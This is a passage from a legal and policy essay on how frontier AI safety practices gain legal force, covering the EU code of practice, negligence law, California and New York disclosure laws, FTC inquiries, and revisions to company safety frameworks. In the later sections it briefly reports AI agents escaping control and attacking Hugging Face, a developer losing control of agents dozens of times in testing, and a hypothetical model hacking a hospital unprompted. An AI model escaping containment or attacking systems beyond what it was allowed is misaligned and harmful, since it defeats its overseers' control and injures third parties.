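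It is uncertain how much the letter contributed to these changes. Google's announcement does not mention it, and the company already worked with the three firms. It had also signed the European Union's code of practice in the meantime, so it had another reason to document its tests more carefully.

The improvement did not cover every release. Early in 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, and at first published no safety results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes Nathan Calvin, who called this "nuts" given the jump in capabilities. Google again claimed an exception and promised to disclose, saying that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework but that it had run extra tests and would share them. Calvin also saw a bad incentive, because companies that publish their risks attract criticism they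 could avoid by publishing nothing.

Critics tend to concentrate on some companies. When the letter appeared, xAI still had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool that February. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google because it was nearby. So the lack of a similar letter to xAI doesn't show that the same parliamentarians accepted what xAI had done.

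The British government's position was less clear. Peter Kyle, later the minister responsible for technology, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its AI legislation to align more closely with the Trump administration. A government may avoid an argument, as Siam did in 1930, for reasons that have little to do with who is right.

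### Meta's refusal to sign the European code

Developers also object when they think a standard is too strict. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Eight days later, Meta announced that it would not sign. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, he also cited a letter in which 44 large European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, asked for a pause in the law.

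Meta rejected the whole EU AI Act code of practice, though it could have made a narrower objection. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the European Commission had already told companies they could opt out of individual chapters.

Meta's refusal to sign the code comes close, in form, to persistent objection. Meta objected early, publicly and unambiguously, and Soares reported that it had still not signed in July 2026. It had already declined to join the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that about 100 companies signed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

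Meta still has the same duties under the EU's AI Act after refusing to sign the code of practice, and it still faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The refusal gave it freedom over how it proves compliance. Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* reports the European Commission's response that companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply, and may face more scrutiny.

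Objections from industry as a whole seem to have achieved more. In July 2025 the European Commission rejected a delay, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. By November he was acknowledging concerns from companies and member states, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The amendments that followed postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports both these delays and the start of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The European Union therefore delayed other parts of the Act but kept the duties that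 Meta's refusal concerned.

After raising its objection, Meta signed the White House accord in September 2026, which its chief executive had drafted and which includes an external auditor. Meta can still reject the form of outside scrutiny that the EU prefers, but it can no longer easily argue that all outside scrutiny is unreasonable.

In October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder, a model that will test this arrangement and that Meta says matches ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, which affects how it must file in Europe. If Meta shows by its own methods that it manages the model's risks as well as the companies that signed, its refusal to sign will look like a disagreement about paperwork. If it cannot, the European Commission will have to decide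 whether to act on its warning about scrutiny.

### xAI signs one chapter

xAI did what Meta had chosen not to do. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and on 31 July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign only the last. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its statement that it "supports AI safety" but considers other parts of the Act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions overreach.

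The European Commission accepted xAI's partial signature. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published, lists xAI separately from the full signatories and explains that the company must use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. As with Meta, the objection changed the method of compliance but not the law.

xAI rejected two chapters and signed the third, on safety. This made it harder for the company to dispute the safety chapter later, because it cannot plausibly say that it never considered it. But xAI signed in the same month that it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and a month later it had still not published one. That makes its statement of support for AI safety much less convincing.

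Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that follows a rule it has criticised may feel bound by it, or may just want the benefits of signing, which include less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatures on the code are therefore weak evidence of what the companies would do without the Act.

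### Exempting one company or blocking a standard

Whether these refusals could stop a standard from forming depends on the chapter of the code. Of the five American developers in the earlier count of outside evaluations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta therefore looks like a lone objector to the safety chapter. Two of the five refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, which is enough to cast doubt on whether a general practice exists.

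Adding the nine Chinese companies whose safety results SemiAnalysis studied, none of which is on the European Commission's list, changes the count to four signatories of the safety chapter among 14 developers, or 29%. But a missing signature is weaker evidence than Meta's refusal, because a company may not sell its models in Europe, may not have considered the code, or may prefer to comply in another way. If a company regularly releases powerful models without the chapter's precautions, that is evidence against a general practice, but it does not show that the company claims a right to omit them. A company that had never claimed that right could not later present itself as having objected all along.

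## How does an industry practice acquire legal force?

A developer can refuse to sign a code of practice, as Meta did, but it is still subject to negligence law. Courts, legislatures and regulators can all give an industry practice legal force even if a developer objects. They differ in how much weight they give the practice, and in whether a developer can defend itself by showing that its competitors are no more careful.

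### Radios on tugboats, 1928–1932

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radio receivers, which would have picked up weather warnings. One tug line supplied receivers, but the others left crew members to bring their own. Judge Learned Hand wrote that ordinary practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the final decision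 on whether a careful owner would have installed one belonged to the courts.

American negligence law treats careful and lax customs differently. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, the bathtub-door case, the landlord's failure to follow a careful custom could count against him. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-related industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following a lax custom is much weaker evidence for the defence. Even obeying safety regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

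A developer that skipped outside tests and pointed out that most of the industry skips them too would be in the tug owner's position. Its best defense would be that outside evaluation is often rushed and not yet as dependable as a radio. A jury might still decide that an incomplete test was better than none.

### Hand's formula and a skipped evaluation

Hand later proposed a test for when a precaution is required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The man employed to stay aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of keeping him there (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Under this test, an owner is negligent if they omit a precaution when B is less than P × L.

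Suppose three weeks of outside testing would cost a developer $4 million in fees and delayed sales. Without the tests, there is a 2% chance that attackers will use the model to cause $500 million of damage. The tests would lower that chance to 1% by finding some weaknesses in the model's safeguards. This would reduce the expected loss by 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is more than the tests cost, so skipping them is careless.

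Modest changes to these invented numbers reverse the result:

| Case | Cost of tests | Fall in chance of attack | Damage if attacked | Expected loss avoided | Careless to skip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4 million | 1 point | $500 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Longer delay | $8 million | 1 point | $500 million | $5 million | No |
| Weaker tests | $4 million | 0.5 points | $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
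| Weaker tests, more dangerous model | $4 million | 0.5 points | $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |

In the original example, the tests are worth their cost if they lower the chance of an attack by at least 0.8 percentage points. Either side would find it hard to prove a figure that precise. Experts for the victim and the developer could defend very different estimates, and the verdict would depend on whom the jury believed.

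Industry custom can help a jury that lacks good figures for a precaution's costs and benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay for outside tests, a similar company can hardly call the cost excessive. If nobody pays for them, the jury may infer that the tests are not worth the money, or that the whole industry has underestimated the danger. Because the negligence formula weighs a precaution's cost against the expected harm, it gives the jury a reason to ask which inference is right instead of accepting the custom.

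The formula also assumes that a careless developer will pay for all the damage it causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a lawsuit cannot give a company enough reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth. If a model caused $200 billion of damage and its developer was worth $50 billion, at least three quarters of the loss would fall on other people.

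A victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Risky conduct alone does not support a claim, however reprehensible it is (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). In the earlier example of an attack on a hospital's network, the hospital would have to show that an outside test would probably have revealed the weakness the attackers used. The developer could hardly answer that it would have ignored the finding, since that would have been careless too. But it could argue that evaluators with three weeks and limited access would have missed the weakness.

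### Ramakrishnan on foundation models

Much of the legal scholarship on AI has been hostile to negligence. One alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which frontier AI systems run. He argues that a flexible standard suits models with so many uses, and that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. A developer that had to pay for every harm, but could not charge for every benefit, might withhold a model that did more good than harm.

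Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law:

1. Developers should owe a wider duty of care. It would cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.
2. Courts should adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability law. If a model acts much as a criminal would, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the victim could go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

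Suppose a company's model breaks into a hospital's network without anyone telling it to. Under the malfunction doctrine, the hospital could get its case to a jury without showing how other developers contain their models. The developer could still cite a lax industry custom, but it could not have the case dismissed because the industry lacks a careful one. Common practice might also influence which expectations of safe performance count as legitimate.

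Ramakrishnan also notes that liability, perversely, gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. An internal report on a dangerous capability may help the company fix it, but it may also become a victim's best evidence in court. Liability could therefore discourage the voluntary tests that would develop into a careful industry custom. He concludes that liability is not enough on its own, and that government institutions or credible neutral experts need power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

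### Are the norms settled enough for a court?

Choi doubts that courts can easily identify reasonable practice in software. Despite long efforts to define it, developers remain divided into factions, and there is little evidence that any approach is clearly safer. The AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". If experts cannot agree on what to measure, a jury has little basis for deciding that a developer measured too little.

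Choi suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers, called customary care, might fit AI developers better. Under this standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice of their field, and following a minority school of thought is enough to avoid liability. Choi sees two advantages over letting the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to testify about what the custom is, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

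A lax industry practice would help a defendant far more if courts applied a standard of customary care. Hand could find the tug owner careless because he was free to judge the whole industry, but a court applying customary care would mostly ask whether the owner had done what others did. Medicine has some protection against low customs because doctors need long training and a licence, and owe duties to their patients. AI developers don't belong to a comparable profession, and a handful of competitors could set a low custom that would shield all of them from liability.

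In 2024, Choi also saw grounds for expecting agreement, as there were few developers and their methods were similar. Frontier developers have since converged on publishing safety frameworks and system cards, but not on the thresholds inside them. A court could therefore use the practice of publishing to judge a leading developer that published nothing, but it would find it much harder to decide how good at hacking a model must be before a careful company restricts it.

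Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that voluntary standards such as NIST's framework are becoming de facto legal requirements. It quotes rulings that call industry standards "often highly probative" and admit advisory guidelines as evidence. Those rulings come from cases against a school district and a cruise line, so they only suggest how courts may treat AI standards.

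Fryc writes that when courts consider punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, they often treat following industry standards as a sign of good faith. But they have made exceptions for companies that knew of a remaining danger and did not warn people or fix it, and for a manufacturer that resisted safer designs to save money. A developer whose staff had warned it about a model could therefore get little help from showing that its rivals took the same risk.

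### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Legislators can also refer to industry practice without saying what it must contain. California's S.B. 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's safety framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects. The first is how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Others include capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of internal use.

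According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could probably comply on outside evaluation by writing in its framework that it hires evaluators when it considers them useful. If it later released a model without outside evaluation and disclosed that, it would have followed both its framework and the law.

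S.B. 53 is also direct evidence that an industry practice can become a model for legislation. In its findings, the legislature states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. It adds that reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, so a compulsory rule was necessary.

The law binds developers mainly by requiring them to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises a test and skips it, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the invented example, where the tests cost $4 million, a developer would save $3 million by skipping them and paying the maximum for a single violation. It could avoid the penalty altogether by promising less, since the law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification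 within 30 days.

S.B. 53 also lets developers withhold some evidence. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This makes part of Anthropic's promise about redactions a legal duty for all large developers. But the duty applies to what a company removes from a document, so if OpenAI never wrote its limit on lost monitoring ability into its framework, leaving the figure out may not count as a redaction.

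New York initially passed a stricter law. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the original RAISE Act as requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Judges would have had to decide what was reasonable, much as Hand did. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's.

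The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses almost the same words about best practices and has the same rules on redaction. It differs from S.B. 53 on several other points:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each subject |
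| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office power to make rules. The act's demand for detail could matter more than its higher penalties if that office rejects frameworks that are too vague to test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's stricter law with these two.

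Neither California nor New York lets a developer use compliance as a general defence. Both statutes state that their duties add to those under other laws, so a hospital could still sue a compliant developer for negligence. The statutes indirectly benefit developers with lax practices, because a developer that commits to little in its framework can easily comply.

How officials first apply the laws will therefore matter a great deal. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while the government checks their claims. Ziosi expects early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be, to influence how the state manages AI risks for years. If officials accept a one-line account of outside evaluation from the first developer, later developers can cite it as a precedent.

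The statutes also leave gaps. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that S.B. 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

### Safe harbours

Texas's AI act, as Fryc explains, gives developers an affirmative defence if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. California offers no such defence. An affirmative defence lets a company escape liability even if the accusation against it is otherwise true. The Texas defence applies when the state's attorney general enforces the act, but it does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

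Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits by injured people. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". It would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data and foreseeable risks, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

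These bills would give industry practice more legal force than Texas does. A government agency wrote NIST's framework, and developers cannot lower its requirements by behaving badly, but "industry best practices" have no fixed text. If most developers tested models only with their own staff, a company that did the same could claim protection, and a court would have to decide whether "best" means better than usual. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge can find a whole industry careless, but a safe harbour tied to industry practice could take that power away.

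A safe harbour can still raise standards among companies that would otherwise do nothing, because it rewards them for testing. The data sheet would also give officials evidence they now lack. The danger is greatest when legislators grant the protection before a careful practice exists. They can change their minds, though. Colorado's AI act originally required companies that use AI to follow a recognised risk framework and gave those that complied a defence, but a state working group's proposed revision removed the references to outside standards.

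ARI would have a federal agency start a formal process to identify the best practices that emerge from industry commitments and make them legally binding. This would avoid treating a practice as good enough just because it is common, though developers would lobby the agency and would know more about the technology than its staff.

### "State of the art" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The safety chapter of the code of practice explains what this means for companies that sign the code. It distinguishes the state of the art from best practice, which is what developers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and is the forefront of research, governance and technology.

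Signatories promise safety frameworks and evaluations that meet the higher standard, the state of the art. If one developer publishes a better way to detect dangerous capabilities, its competitors will struggle to call an older method state of the art. The European Commission's AI Office can then press them to adopt the new one, although no legislator has mentioned it. A careful practice can therefore become a duty while only one company follows it, much sooner than it would under negligence law.

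In principle, a developer cannot excuse a lax practice by showing that it is common, because the state of the art can be well ahead of what most companies do. But officials have to find out what the state of the art is, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. A developer that keeps an effective monitoring method secret does not raise the standard for anyone else. If every developer did this, the state of the art that officials could see would lag behind the real one.

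The code also lets developers compare a new model with an earlier one. Signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model, but they may skip this if the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. Broadly, this means that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability and has no known differences in design or safeguards that suggest greater risk. Developers may also skip outside evaluation if they search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

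Suppose a developer has a model fully evaluated in January and releases a cheaper version in May. If the cheaper version is no more capable and has the same safeguards, another round of outside tests would probably reveal little. Google reasoned similarly when it relied on outsiders' tests of an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison could also carry a low standard forward, because a reference model can predate the code's publication in July 2025, and developers had made fewer promises about testing before then. Two things limit this risk. Frontier models have become much more capable since early 2025, so developers cannot claim that their strongest new models resemble models from that time. A developer must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so it usually has to choose one of its own past releases rather than a competitor's model, unless the competitor's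 weights are public.

### Published promises and the FTC

Consumer protection law can hold a developer to a promise even if no other company makes the same promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

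The FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham shows how both rules can incorporate industry practice. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained the payment card details of hundreds of thousands of guests. Wyndham had promised in its privacy policy to protect guests' information with "industry standard practices". The FTC alleged that the company stored card details in readable text and used easily guessed passwords, which made the policy deceptive and the poor security unfair. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could treat inadequate data security as an unfair practice, and Wyndham later settled.

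Wyndham did not have to mention industry standards, but once it did, the FTC could measure its conduct against them. A developer that advertises "industry-leading" safety tests takes a similar risk. The White House accord has no penalties of its own, but if a company that signed it falsely told customers that it had an external auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

In October 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency could use the marketing material and incident records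 to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, so it is not yet clear from the inquiry which promises the FTC would enforce.

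California has gone further by suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but that in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company broke its own internal policies and missed signs that the agents had escaped. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

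If the court accepts these allegations, OpenAI's statements about its safeguards will have created a legal risk that it could have avoided by saying nothing. The state can also apply these general laws to an incident that S.B. 53 did not cover. Florida also alleges deception. Its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings.

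Lax industry practice is a poor defence to a claim of deception. If OpenAI promised constant monitoring and did not provide it, it does not matter that its rivals monitored no better. Industry practice matters more in claims of unfairness or nuisance, where a court weighs harm against benefit. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic has also switched safeguards off for tests. The state could reply that switching them off makes it more important to contain the model during the test.

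The weakness of this approach is that it penalises companies for what they say, so a developer can reduce its exposure by replacing "we test every model with outside experts" with "we may consult outside experts". California and New York only partly prevent this, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about the framework that a large developer must publish.

### Trade usage in contracts

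A customer can write a developer's policy into an agreement and then sue if the developer breaks it. Even when an agreement does not mention a practice, a court may use the practice to interpret the agreement or fill a gap in it. A policy that appears only on the developer's website is not usually a contract with everyone who reads it.

American commercial law calls such a practice a usage of trade. The Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted, defines it as a practice so regular in a trade "as to justify an expectation that it will be observed". This is close to the definition of a de facto standard, but a judge or jury can enforce a usage of trade. The party relying on the usage has to prove that it exists, but not that anyone followed it from a sense of duty, so the test is easier to meet than the one for customary international law.

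*Nanakuli Paving v. Shell Oil* (1981) shows that a trade usage can affect even a price set by contract. Shell supplied asphalt to a paving company in Hawaii under a contract that set the price at whatever Shell was charging on delivery. When Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton, the company had already bid for jobs at the old price. It argued that asphalt suppliers on Oahu always kept the old price for such work. A jury agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict, although the market had only two main suppliers. The small number of frontier developers would therefore not prevent a court from finding a usage among them.

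Suppose a hospital pays for access to a model under a contract that does not mention safety reports, and the developer then replaces the model with a stronger one without publishing a system card. The hospital could argue that developers regularly publish a system card with each major release, so both sides must have expected one. The hospital would have more difficulty arguing that the contract implied an outside evaluation, because that practice is less regular. The Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales cover goods, and a hosted model is probably a service, but courts apply similar principles to other contracts.

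A lax practice can become a trade usage as easily as a strict one. If developers regularly change their safeguards without telling customers, a developer could argue that the hospital accepted this when it signed. Courts applying trade usage, unlike those deciding negligence, do not consider whether a careful company would have behaved differently, although they can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. The hospital's patients would usually have no claim under the contract because they never signed it.

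Clear contract wording normally overrides a trade usage, despite the generous reading in Shell's case. A developer that does not want to owe its customers a system card can say so in its standard terms. Large customers may be able to negotiate, but most customers have to accept the terms or buy from a competitor, which may have copied the same clause.

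## Do safety practices survive when competitors abandon them?

Customers who can't get a promise into their contracts have to rely on developers to keep their safety practices voluntarily. Developers find this harder when a competitor stops, because continuing to test or delay models is then a burden that the competitor avoids. Whether the practice survives depends partly on how that competitor explains its decision, and international law has a test for interpreting such explanations.

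### The Nicaragua test

In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled largely in its favour. The judges had to consider whether the customary rule against intervention still existed, because several governments had recently supported rebels in other countries.

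The Court answered by looking at how those governments had justified their actions. A state that breaks a rule but denies doing so, or claims an exception that the rule allows, confirms the rule even if its excuse is a bad one. If it claims a new right instead, it is proposing a different rule, and the law may change if other states share the claim in principle. The rule survived the breaches in this case because, the Court found, no state had claimed a general right to help foreign rebels. American officials had given political reasons, such as Nicaragua's ideology and its stock of weapons, but their legal defence was the established right of collective self-defence.

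The test works even when an excuse is insincere, because a government chooses excuses that it expects others to accept. Companies do the same, but the test is harder to apply to safety frameworks because a developer can rewrite its framework before anyone can accuse it of breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, according to Fortune (2025). The second version, from April 2025, allows the release of more dangerous models if their safeguards are sufficient. This version of the *Preparedness Framework* also states that OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a competitor releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards.

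OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this. It must then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless competitor raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's equally capable model blocks only 20%, most attackers will use the rival's model. OpenAI could then let its own figure fall to 60% and argue that this hardly changes the overall risk.

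The weakness of this argument is that the next developer can repeat it. With two poorly safeguarded models on the market, a third adds even less risk. The last condition, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom", prevents OpenAI from weakening its safeguards to its competitor's level. But it sets the minimum according to what the competitor does rather than how much protection the danger requires.

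The duty to acknowledge a change is more useful, because it gives critics something specific to challenge. But OpenAI can take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them.

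### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, made a stronger promise. PC Gamer quotes it as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment too. Similar promises became common. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine, though such conditions don't require a company to halt anything until one of its models meets them.

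On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company also could not achieve some safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called it "currently not possible" to protect a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it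 would easily comply, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its pledge because it expected competitors not to pause, before any of them had tested the pledge.

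An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do in response to competitors. Two of its three commitments can require a delay, and they apply only to models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
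- If all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Under the third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so costs Anthropic no more, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to finish such models, and only one of the competitors takes strong precautions. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the other competitor lacks strong precautions. A single careless company therefore frees Anthropic from any duty to delay under the appendix. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, published in July.

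The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some asked why anyone else should make such a pledge if Anthropic could not. Their criticism suggests they had regarded the pledge as binding, but it also shows how the revision could serve as a precedent.

The Nicaragua test sorts these and earlier departures as follows:

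| Departure | Explanation | Effect on the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report (2025) | The release is experimental | Confirms it |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card (2025) | It is not a frontier model | Confirms it for frontier models |
| Google drops its pledge not to develop AI for weapons (2025) | Competition and geopolitics | Rejects it |
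| OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards (2025) | A competitor may already have raised the risk | Claims a new exception |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge to pause (2026) | One company cannot contain the risk alone | Proposes a conditional duty instead |

### Two studies of company promises

Under the test, a new claim changes the rule only if others share it. Two studies give some idea of how well companies keep their promises and whether they are weakening those promises together.

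In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined the promises that companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for answers in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

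OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret. Some hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The study also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether companies were becoming more or less careful, or whether the promises had changed their behaviour.

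The second study does look at change. In July 2026 an NPR station carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio item about a review by the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had compiled evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+):

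| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
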